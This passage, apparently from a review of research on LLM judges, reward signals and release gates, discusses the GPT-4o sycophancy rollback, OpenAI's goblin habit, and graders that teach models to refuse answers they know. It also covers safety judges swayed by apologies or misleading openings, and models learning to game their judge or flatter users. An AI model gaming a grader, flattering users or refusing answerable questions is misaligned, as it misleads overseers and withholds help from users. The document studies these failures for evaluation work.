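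The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model trained on such examples can pick up the habit without being trained with the Nerdy prompt or its reward. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses left out of the comparison.

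OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless clearly relevant to the user's request.

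All of this comes from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from an LLM judge, a trained reward model or some other grader, so the case shows what a flawed reward can do but may not involve an LLM judge. OpenAI also doesn't describe a comparison model trained without the reward.

*Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that goblin use rose by 3,881.4% under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but fell by 3.2% under the default one. If that is right, the habit had hardly reached ordinary conversations by GPT-5.4. OpenAI doesn't say which model's training it tracked, so its finding about samples without the Nerdy prompt may concern a different model. The later rise in GPT-5.5 is clearer evidence of spread, but the reused outputs could account for much of it.

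### When a habit leaves its system prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of leak under controlled conditions. They taught two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, four habits, such as using the word "goblin" in every answer. For each habit, they trained a separate copy of each model under each of 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 models, and then tested each copy under the other prompts as well. They measured how well a habit stayed confined to its training prompt by taking its rate under that prompt and subtracting its average rate under the others.

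Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those learned under some more unusual prompts mostly appeared only under those prompts. Before training, the researchers had measured how far each prompt shifted the model's internal activations from their default state. Habits spread less from prompts with larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so the size of the shift accounts for roughly half of the variation in spread for Qwen and a third for Llama.

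On this evidence, a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should have kept the goblin habit mostly to itself. In the study, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under a playful prompt than elsewhere. The researchers then trained the model to respond to general web text under the playful prompt as it would by default, and taught the habits again. The gap for goblins fell only to 51.3 points, while the gap for sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong solution) fell from 26.0 to 5.6. The similarity between responses under a prompt and the default responses thus seems to cause some of the spread, but how much varies a lot between habits.

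The 120 models learned by imitating example answers, not from a reward, so the results are more relevant to OpenAI's reused outputs than to the Nerdy reward. They also give a reason to doubt that the Codex instruction is a lasting remedy, because an instruction can suppress a trained habit without removing it. Qwen3-4B accepted no harmful requests before Zhao and colleagues trained it to accept them, and it accepted all of them afterward. With a system prompt telling it to refuse, the trained model still accepted 26.2%.

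### What a grader teaches about new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied rewards in 814 training runs that taught Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to give a short answer to a factual question or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only when the grader was more likely than not to accept. Each run trained the model with GRPO on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key, five open LLM judges, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers had placed by hand.

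Yue and Vance compared different kinds of error by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions. A value of 0 means the effect did not carry over to new questions, and a value of 1 means it carried over in full.

| The grader's error | Carried over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepting arbitrary wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges would reject | 0.09 |
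| Rejecting correct answers, as a strict judge does | 0.17 to 0.27 |
| Accepting long answers even when wrong | 0.67 |
| Rejecting correct answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

The first two rows are easy to understand. If a judge accepts a wrong date for one battle, the model can memorise that date, but it learns nothing it could apply to another battle.

More surprisingly, a grader's correct knowledge hardly carried over either. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with its untrained version, which answered every question 32 times and said "I don't know" on the questions where its answers agreed least. Both abstained equally often. On new questions, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points out of 100 below their untrained versions. Models trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above theirs, which could be chance. The better-informed graders' knowledge led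 to about one extra corrected answer per hundred questions. Training still reduced computation, because the trained model generated only one answer per question instead of 32.

By contrast, a preference for long answers carried over to new questions in all eight runs. The researchers built the grader for these runs to accept correct answers as usual, but also to accept wrong answers of five words or more 80% of the time. That preference is much cruder than that of most judges, but the OLMo judge, an ordinary one, had a similar effect. With that judge, Llama's answers to one set of questions grew from 15 to about 30 characters.

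Here the change seems to have helped. Of the questions that Llama had got wrong before training and still chose to answer afterwards, it now got about a third right, compared with 12% after training on the answer key. Yue and Vance read fourteen of these answers and found that most simply corrected a year or a place within a full sentence, though their grading was generous to a few. In another case the carry-over was clearly harmful. A smaller Granite model, trained without the usual penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

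### The capitals of former states

The last row of the table covers kinds of question. Yue and Vance examined one kind closely, using questions they wrote about the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, and 65 present-day ones. None of these questions appeared in training. Before training, Llama gave the right capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones.

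The training set contained 17 other questions about former states' capitals. Llama answered twelve correctly, but the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected eleven of those twelve answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 former states' capitals it had known, but for only 1% of the present-day capitals. It still knew most of the capitals it refused to name. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of them correctly.

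The judge did not rate most of these answers as wrong. By default, it accepted any answer it rated more likely right than wrong. That included about half of Llama's wrong answers, and the model learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers therefore made the judge stricter until it accepted only 35% of Llama's original answers, which meant an answer needed a rating above 0.98. The judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it had rated that answer 0.96.

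To check that the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance changed those verdicts and nothing else:

1. They set the Qwen judge to a more lenient level, at which it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and recorded which correct training answers it rejected.
2. They replaced the judge with this fixed record and accepted wrong answers at random, 38% of the time.
3. They made two versions of the record. One accepted all twelve correct answers about former states, and the other rejected all twelve.
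4. They trained three copies of Llama on each version and asked every copy about the unseen capitals.

The verdicts on twelve of the 750 training questions largely determined whether the model would answer questions about the capitals of former states. Copies trained with the twelve answers accepted refused 0%, 1% and 13% of these questions, an average of 5%. When the twelve were rejected, the copies refused 79%, 93% and 100%, an average of 90%. Refusals of questions about present-day capitals stayed at 2% or less on average.

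Even fewer rejections may be enough. In a version based on a stricter judge, Llama refused 31% of the capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve. For Qwen, the corresponding figures were 15%, 41% and 76%. Llama's 31% shows that general strictness causes some of the refusals by itself.

A trained model can also be more extreme than its judge. The strict OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The models trained with this judge refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The reward scheme may explain this. If a judge rejects 84% of correct answers, answering correctly earns an average reward of 0.16, well below the 0.5 for "I don't know". If it rejects 46%, answering correctly earns 0.54,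 slightly more than "I don't know". A policy that always chose the option with the higher reward would therefore refuse every question about former states and answer every question about present-day states. This can't be the whole explanation, because a rule based on expected reward failed to predict the differences between judges.

Models trained with strict judges also refused 83% of the "In what country is X?" questions that Llama had reliably answered correctly, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. At the more lenient level, Llama lost about 40% of its correct answers on the capitals of former states with two of the four judges tested, and 3% and 7% with the other two.

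### Why the usual measures hide the loss

A developer who tracked only the abstention rate on ordinary test questions would have missed the problem. In the twelve-verdict experiment, the copies that refused nearly all questions about the capitals of former states said "I don't know" to 6% of the ordinary questions, compared with 8% for the copies that still answered questions about those capitals.

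A developer tracking accuracy would have noticed little either. Only eleven of the 750 ordinary test questions were about former-state capitals that Llama knew, so refusing all eleven lowers accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. The average reward fell from 74.1 to 71.4, but a developer would have had no reason to connect a drop of that size with one category of question.

With the real judges, too, refusals shifted from some kinds of question to others. Such a shift can leave the overall abstention rate unchanged. For example, on a test with 100 questions of each of two kinds, a model that refuses 20 of each kind and a model that refuses 38 of one and 2 of the other both abstain on 20% of the test. Per 100 new questions, models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 whose answers they knew, and models trained with random rejections refused 26.6 at the same overall abstention rate.

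Counting refusals separately for each kind of question reveals the loss. Yue and Vance also suggest checking the judge before training by having it score the answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and counting the rejections for each kind of question. Using several similar judges is less useful, since a majority vote of five led to the same loss.

### How far the two cases reach

In both the goblin and the capitals examples, the model could apply what it had learned because the relevant feature was visible in the new prompt or in its own answer. A creature metaphor, like a long sentence, can fit into an answer on almost any subject, and a question about a former state is recognisable even when that state is new to the model.

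But Llama kept answering questions about present-day states, while mentions of goblins apparently spread from the Nerdy prompt to others. The difference may be that Llama's training also included many questions about present-day capitals, and the grader accepted most of its answers to them. When Yue and Vance randomly spread the same number of rejections across the training questions, many fell on both kinds of capitals, and Llama then refused 95% of questions about former-state capitals and 60% of those about present-day ones. OpenAI describes no reward that discouraged mentioning goblins outside the Nerdy prompt, so there may have been little to stop the habit from spreading. Its account has too little detail to test this explanation.

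Neither case shows how often this kind of spread occurs. Yue and Vance worked with short factual answers and used a penalty that kept their models close to their original behaviour. Without the penalty, between 22% and 94% of the answers to new questions changed. Three smaller models showed the same pattern more weakly. Yue and Vance also looked for a similar effect in open-ended requests, but could not test for it because the judges' rejections there were not concentrated in particular categories. It remains unknown whether, for example, a judge that grades medical advice could teach a model to avoid a whole group of conditions. The goblin case shows that a habit can spread in a large commercial model used for open-ended conversation, but it lacked a controlled comparison.

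### Whether judges make answers more alike

Training on a judge's scores may also make a model's answers more alike in general. There is little direct evidence of this, and a judge's influence is hard to separate from that of human feedback or imitation.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, come closest to isolating a judge's effect. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems and used a larger Qwen model as a judge to reward variety. The judge grouped the model's correct solutions to each problem by approach, and each solution in a group of n earned a bonus of 1/√n. If six solutions used algebra and two used geometry, each algebraic one would earn 0.41 and each geometric one 0.71. GPT-5.2, an outside judge that had agreed with human labels on 85% of 80 pairs, then counted the approaches too.

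| Training | Approaches per 16 correct solutions, outside judge | Same, training judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Judge's bonus for variety added | 1.43 | 1.66 |

Variety fell by 38% according to the outside judge but by only 18% according to the judge that gave the bonus. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to write solutions that looked different only to that judge. However, the judge did not cause the whole loss, since rewarding correct answers alone cut variety by 22%. A method that rewarded differences in wording, without an LLM judge, ended at 1.52 approaches, not far above 1.43. The experiment covers one small model and one subject, and it measures variety in solution methods, not style.

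In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed an open model, Olmo 3, through each stage of its training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the Instruct version, training the model to imitate example answers removed 38% of the original variety. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, some of them chosen by a GPT judge, removed another 23%, and reinforcement learning another 5%. The judge may have contributed to the second loss, but the data for that stage also differed in other ways, so the study can't isolate the judge's effect. Imitation removed more variety than the later stages, particularly in the Think version, where it removed 62% with examples from just two teacher models.

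These losses were in variety of meaning. The variety of word sequences stayed stable or rose. In the Think version's stories, it rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A measure of word sequences would hardly register a single overused word like "goblin". GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, still preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect that a model's sixteen stories resemble each other.

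Research on overused words points mainly to human feedback as the cause. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work up to October 2026. In a 2024 study it describes, Juzek and Ward identified 21 words that had become more common in scientific abstracts and that GPT-3.5 also used more than people did. Training on people's preferences was a plausible cause, but the study did not establish it. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models.

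A clearer test would be to train two copies of one model on the same pairs of answers, with an LLM judge choosing the better answer in each pair for one copy and people choosing for the other. Researchers could then compare how often each copy used particular words on prompts outside the training set.

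## Deciding whether to release a model

A release gate usually requires a new version of a model to beat the current one by a set margin and pass safety checks. LLM judges can score both the comparison and the safety checks, and an error in either affects every user of the product.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a ChatGPT update went through at the time:

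- offline evaluations, which test skills such as mathematics and coding, personality and general usefulness on fixed datasets,
- hands-on testing by experienced staff,
- safety evaluations, which could block a launch and mostly covered direct harm by malicious users,
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and OpenAI compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

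OpenAI doesn't say which of these checks used LLM judges. The offline and safety evaluations are the most likely to have used them, because they involve grading many answers before any user sees the model.

### What longer answers do to a 52% gate

Suppose a release rule requires a win rate of 52% against the current version, and the candidate is exactly as good but its answers are one standard deviation longer. With the length bonus of 0.163 that Katoch and colleagues estimated for GPT-4, the candidate's expected win rate is σ(0.163), or 54.1%, which is enough to pass.

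As on a leaderboard, more comparisons make the mistake more likely. This candidate passes about 90% of the time with 1,000 comparisons and almost always with 10,000.

The same bias also holds back good candidates that write concisely. To reach 52% with this judge, a candidate needs a different true win rate depending on its length:

| Candidate's answers | Win rate it would need with an unbiased judge |
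|---|---|
| one standard deviation longer | 47.9% |
| equally long | 52.0% |
| one standard deviation shorter | 56.0% |

Two versions of one model may differ in length by less than a standard deviation, but a difference of half a standard deviation is enough to raise an equally good candidate's win rate to 52%. The risk is greater if the developer also used the judge in training, because the candidate will then probably have shifted towards whatever the judge favours.

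### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see a problem. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

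OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a useful signal to the reward can make training favour flattery. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. Training on the primary signal alone would favour the honest answer. If user ratings count for 30% of the reward and the primary signal for the rest, the honest answer gets 0.71 and the flattering one 0.73, so training favours the flattering answer.

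The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

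The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, so training had probably already pushed the model towards answers that users would rate highly. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post after the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

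The known faulty signal came from people, and OpenAI doesn't say whether LLM judges contributed, so the case shows the danger of proxy scores in general. As with the goblins in later models, a reward meant to encourage one thing also encouraged another. An LLM judge that favors agreeable answers could cause the same failure, and adding human ratings to the release checks might not catch it.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release evaluations. It committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an early trial for volunteers, and revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more.

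Giving testers' doubts more weight will hold back some good updates. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so this one case isn't enough to judge how reliable their impressions are.

### Safety judges and the wording of an answer

The safety part of a release gate often depends on a judge that labels answers as safe or unsafe, or picks the safer of two. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether wording alone could change such judges' verdicts. The study used 576 prompts on misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material, with 2,303 pairs of answers from various models. Three people and 11 LLM judges from five model families compared each pair.

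The researchers then altered the answers without changing what they told the user. For example, they put an apology and a refusal in front of an answer that still complied, or had a model reword the answer at greater length. In one test, each judge compared an altered answer with its original, so the right verdict was a tie. In a second, more realistic test, the judge compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how much a model's win rate changed when they altered all its answers.

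The table gives results for six of the judges, in percentage points. A positive number means that the judge favoured the altered answers.

| Judge | Apology, against own original | Apology, change in win rate | Longer wording, against own original | Longer wording, change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 |
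| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 |

The paper's headline figure, a preference for apologies of up to 98%, comes from the first test. It exaggerates the practical effect, because a judge that fails to call a tie has little besides the apology to base its choice on. The change in win rate is more relevant to a release decision, and 15 points is far more than a typical margin. But that figure applies when every answer from one model begins with an apology. If the effect is proportional, a candidate whose rate of apologising is 20 percentage points higher would gain about three points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

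Longer wording had almost no effect on win rates, and several judges favored the original answer over a longer version of it. A length bias measured on general questions may therefore not apply to safety verdicts. The order of the answers had a larger effect than either kind of wording, changing win rates by up to 29 points.

Agreement with people poorly predicted which judges would resist these effects. Larger models agreed with the human annotators more often than smaller ones but were not consistently harder to sway. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, did better than most single judges, though apologies and answer order still influenced it.

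These judges date from 2023 and 2024. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with some newer ones. They added fixed sentences before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, without changing the replies themselves. Most of the eight judges hardly changed their verdicts, but two had serious weaknesses. One added opening changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A different opening changed 12.3% of the verdicts from Llama Guard 4, a moderation model from Meta. No addition changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, also a moderation model.

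Taking the majority of three GPT-4o-mini verdicts lowered the figure only from 19.9% to 18.2%. A shorter prompt that told the judge to consider only harmful content cut it to 1.7%. The original prompt had already told the judge to ignore tone, so a developer can't assume that such an instruction works without testing it.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test the most capable models as judges, and the openings that worked best were ones they had written to mislead the judges. An ordinary model might seldom produce such openings by chance, but a policy trained on a safety judge's verdicts could learn to produce them, because they raise its reward without requiring it to refuse anything.

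### How the judge's prompt changes a safety score

A safety score depends on how the developer words the judge's instructions, even when the answers being judged stay the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label six models' answers to 400 harmful requests, using 12 prompts that were worded differently but defined harm the same way. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, while GPT-4.1's share ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. If a developer required a share of 20% or less for release, whether DeepSeek V3 passed would depend on the wording of the prompt.

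Using the same prompt for the old and new versions removes much of this problem, but not when their harmful rates are close. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) but a lower one under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 points for cybercrime. A single overall rate can therefore make a safety test look less stable than it is for the most dangerous requests. Zhang had no human labels, so the results show that the prompts led to different verdicts but not which prompt was right.

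A safety judge could also block a candidate model for correctly following the developer's own safety policy. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that safety judges mostly apply their own definition of "unsafe", even when their instructions give a different one. If a medical service allows answers about drug doses that a general chatbot should refuse, for instance, the judge may still count those answers as unsafe.

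### Whether a better score predicts a better outcome

A judge may agree well with human graders and still be a poor basis for a release decision. The developer needs to know whether an improvement in the judge's score predicts an improvement for users. Published comparisons of judge scores with live results are hard to find, and this gap is the greatest weakness in the evidence on LLM judges.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, sets out what a developer would need before skipping a live A/B test. The developer uses past product changes to estimate how well a change in offline score predicts the A/B test result. The developer then ships a new change, drops it or runs an A/B test, depending on how likely the prediction is to be wrong.

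Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, illustrates this with an invented customer-support agent. If x is the measured gain in the offline score, his assumptions give

expected online gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5),

in percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.216 around that value. An offline gain of 1 point predicts an online gain of about 0.10, which leaves a 33% chance that the change doesn't help users or actually harms them. To reduce that chance to 10%, the offline gain must be 2.94 points. In this example, 14% of changes clear that bar, 6% are bad enough to stop, and the other 80% still need an A/B test. This is with a fairly good offline score, whose true effects explain 60% of the variation in online effects.

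A judge can also reverse the sign of a result if it is slightly less accurate on the new version's answers. Suppose the share of correct answers rises from 63% to 65%. The judge accepts 90% of the old version's correct answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because their style is less familiar, and it wrongly accepts 5% of the incorrect answers from both:

- old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
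- new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The judge scores the new version 0.25 points lower than the old one, although the new version is 2 points better. This can happen when the judge is more accurate on one version than on the other, and self-preference is one possible cause of that difference. When the judge is equally accurate on both, its errors shrink the measured improvement but don't reverse it.

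Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real A/B tests of headlines from the website Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini scored how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was the click rate. The scores explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. The rule would have required an offline gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent every headline to a live test. Clear headlines don't necessarily attract more clicks, so this is weak evidence about judges in general, but it shows that a precise score can be almost useless for predicting a different outcome.

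### Evidence from live products

The largest relevant set of results comes from Meta. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) compared offline predictions with 489 results from 27 live experiments on a conversational assistant. The outcome was user engagement over seven days. The paper scored predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted effects that proved right with the share of real effects that were predicted.

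Five evaluation tools already in use at Meta had F1 scores between 0% and 46.7% on a subset of 157 results. Some were model-based judges and others were rule-based checkers, but the researchers don't say which. Their own method scored 72.4% on the same results. It combines other information about the candidate with a classifier trained to predict whether a user will soon return.

Much of the full method's accuracy came from that other information. On 113 results from later experiments, the full method scored 81.1% and never predicted the wrong direction, while the classifier alone scored 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times. All 31 errors involved models from different capability tiers, and the full method avoided them because it also took into account which model was in the higher tier. When both models were in the same tier, as they might be in a routine update, the full method scored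 66.7% and the classifier 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. A method that works well for large upgrades may therefore be much less helpful for small ones.

Engagement is also an imperfect measure of benefit. The users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o seemed to like it, so even perfect predictions of user reactions might have supported releasing it.

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash looked at screenshots from 330 A/B tests of web page designs and predicted which page had won. Its agreement with the results was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.141. On the tests with a statistically significant winner, kappa was 0.108, with an interval that included zero. A more expensive Gemini model did no better.

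Using only the judge's confident predictions seemed to help at first, but the improvement did not reappear in 33 predictions on new tests. The judge's unanimous verdicts also matched those from an earlier run in all 31 cases the two runs shared, so consistency did not indicate accuracy. Fifteen human experts did no better than chance either, which suggests that screenshots may contain too little information. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells such predictions, so these mostly negative findings are more credible than a success would have been. But choosing between web pages differs from choosing between language models.

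*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A video service used a judge to help write explanations of its recommendations, then compared users who saw them with users who saw none. Over five weeks, the explanations raised viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and the share of sessions in which people found something to watch by 0.3%. Explanations that met the judge's standard thus had some value, but the experiment didn't test whether those with higher scores helped more.

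Offline and live results can differ because people adapt to a model. If a new version handles long documents well, users may start giving it longer ones, which a fixed set of prompts would not include. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a comparison on the same prompts can't by itself predict an A/B test in which each version changes what users ask. Users' personal histories also affect the results. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users ask test questions from their own accounts. They argue that standard tests miss the effects of personalisation. Even an unbiased judge can't correct for prompts and user histories that the test leaves out.

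### Checking the grader

OpenAI's account of the rollback lists its release checks but doesn't explain how the company validates the graders used in those checks. Readers therefore can't tell from the account whether a good offline score reflected better answers or a grader's preferences.

*Dear Algo* (2026) describes one production team that validates its judge's model version, prompt, rubric, scale, output settings and pass mark together. The team's human audit covers only the setup it uses, so it has to validate the judge again if it changes any of them, as with the bias tests.

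Before a release, the human check should cover answers from both the old and the new version, since a judge validated only on the old one may be less accurate on the new one. In the customer-support example, a drop in the judge's acceptance of correct answers from 90% to 87% was enough to reverse the result. With separate random samples, the developer would need about 900 correct answers from each version just to make that drop twice its standard error. If about 65% of answers are correct, people would have to label almost 1,400 answers per version. A check on 100 answers could find a large drop in accuracy but would probably miss a drop this small.

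Validation also has to continue after the gate comes into use. If a developer stops running A/B tests on candidates with high judge scores, it no longer learns whether those scores still predict good outcomes. Schultzberg recommends running live tests on a random share of these high-scoring candidates, and if necessary on some rejected ones too. The tests have to include candidates that the gate would have passed, because results from borderline cases alone can look normal even when high scores no longer predict what users experience.

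## Correcting for a judge's bias

A developer can change a biased judge's prompt, add more judges, adjust the scores afterwards, pay people to label a sample of the answers, or change how training uses the judge. Each remedy helps with some decisions and not others. For example, human labels can correct a model's win rate, but they don't identify which of four answers a best-of-n system should show a user.

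### Changing the prompt

Soumik tried the cheapest remedies on the five judges whose biases he had measured. He compared nine ways of running a judge, counting the plain prompt as one, and gave his main results for five:

- **Plain:** the judge compares the answers once.
- **Swap:** the judge compares them in both orders, and a disagreement counts as a tie.
- **Rubric:** the judge also scores both answers on five criteria.
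- **Step by step:** the judge reasons before giving its verdict.
- **Combined:** the judge uses the rubric and reasons step by step, in both orders.

The table shows how often each judge matched the human label on 400 MT-Bench pairs.

| Judge | Plain | Swap | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
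| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Soumik tested four remedies on five judges, comparing each with the plain prompt. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of these 20 comparisons would look significant by luck, so he used a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests. Two gains clearly passed it, both from the combined prompt: 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash. Claude's 7.3-point gain from reasoning step by step was borderline. The stricter threshold was about 0.003, and the gain's p-value was 0.0009 in one of his analyses and 0.004 in another, which may be why the paper counts three surviving gains in some places and two in others.

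Flash gained 4.7 points from swapping and Llama gained 4.5 from the combined prompt, but neither gain was statistically significant. No correction significantly helped GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro, although a sample of 400 pairs would probably miss a gain smaller than 4 or 5 points.

Flash with the combined prompt seems to have done about as well as Claude for a fifteenth of the price (roughly $0.001 per comparison against $0.015). Soumik's main claim is that Flash beats more expensive judges, but its lead over Claude is only 1.5 points, well within the margin of error.

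Swapping helps only when a tie can be the right answer. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Flash with the plain prompt called 4%. Swapping raised Flash's share to 13%. On 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is always better, swapping turned correct verdicts into ties. Agreement fell for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points, and the combined prompt lowered Llama's by 13 points. Reasoning step by step didn't lower any judge's agreement on either benchmark, so it is the safest default of the four.

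The prompts that improved agreement did not consistently reduce bias. The combined prompt barely changed the judges' preference for markdown. Claude's score went from +0.68 to +0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.74. The prompt also moved four of the five judges towards longer answers, including GPT-4o, which went from −0.04 to +0.28. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown, to +0.49 for Claude and +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made several judges favour longer answers more. A developer who adopts either prompt for its accuracy should therefore repeat the matched-pair tests.

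Soumik also recommends giving both answers the same formatting before the judge sees them, though this was not one of his nine strategies. Stripping headings and bullet points from both answers takes almost no work and prevents the judge from rewarding them. This suits a leaderboard or release gate meant to compare content, but it is a poor choice when readability counts, and it doesn't correct for length bias.

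### Adding more judges

A panel of five similarly priced judges costs five times as much as one, and it helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, a majority of the five is wrong on only 5.8%. Now suppose that on 15% of pairs the worse answer is longer and all five judges prefer it for its length, while their remaining errors are independent. Each judge is still wrong on 20% of pairs, but the majority is wrong on just over 15%. Adding more judges with the same length bias can't bring the error below 15%.

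Yue and Vance found this kind of overlap among the judges they used to train models on factual questions. When one strict judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The resulting models refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals whose answers they had known, about the same share as models trained with one strict judge.

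A panel is more useful against a bias that its members don't all share. If one judge in five belongs to a model's family, self-preference affects only one vote in five. Judges with opposite biases can also offset each other, as in the safety panel described earlier. Either way, the developer has to measure the judges' biases first.

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried to remove preferences that judges share, without using human labels. Their method measures how the judges' scores rise and fall together across many answers. It separates links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that influence many judges at once, such as quality or a liking for long answers. By default, it treats the strongest factor as quality and weights the judges accordingly.

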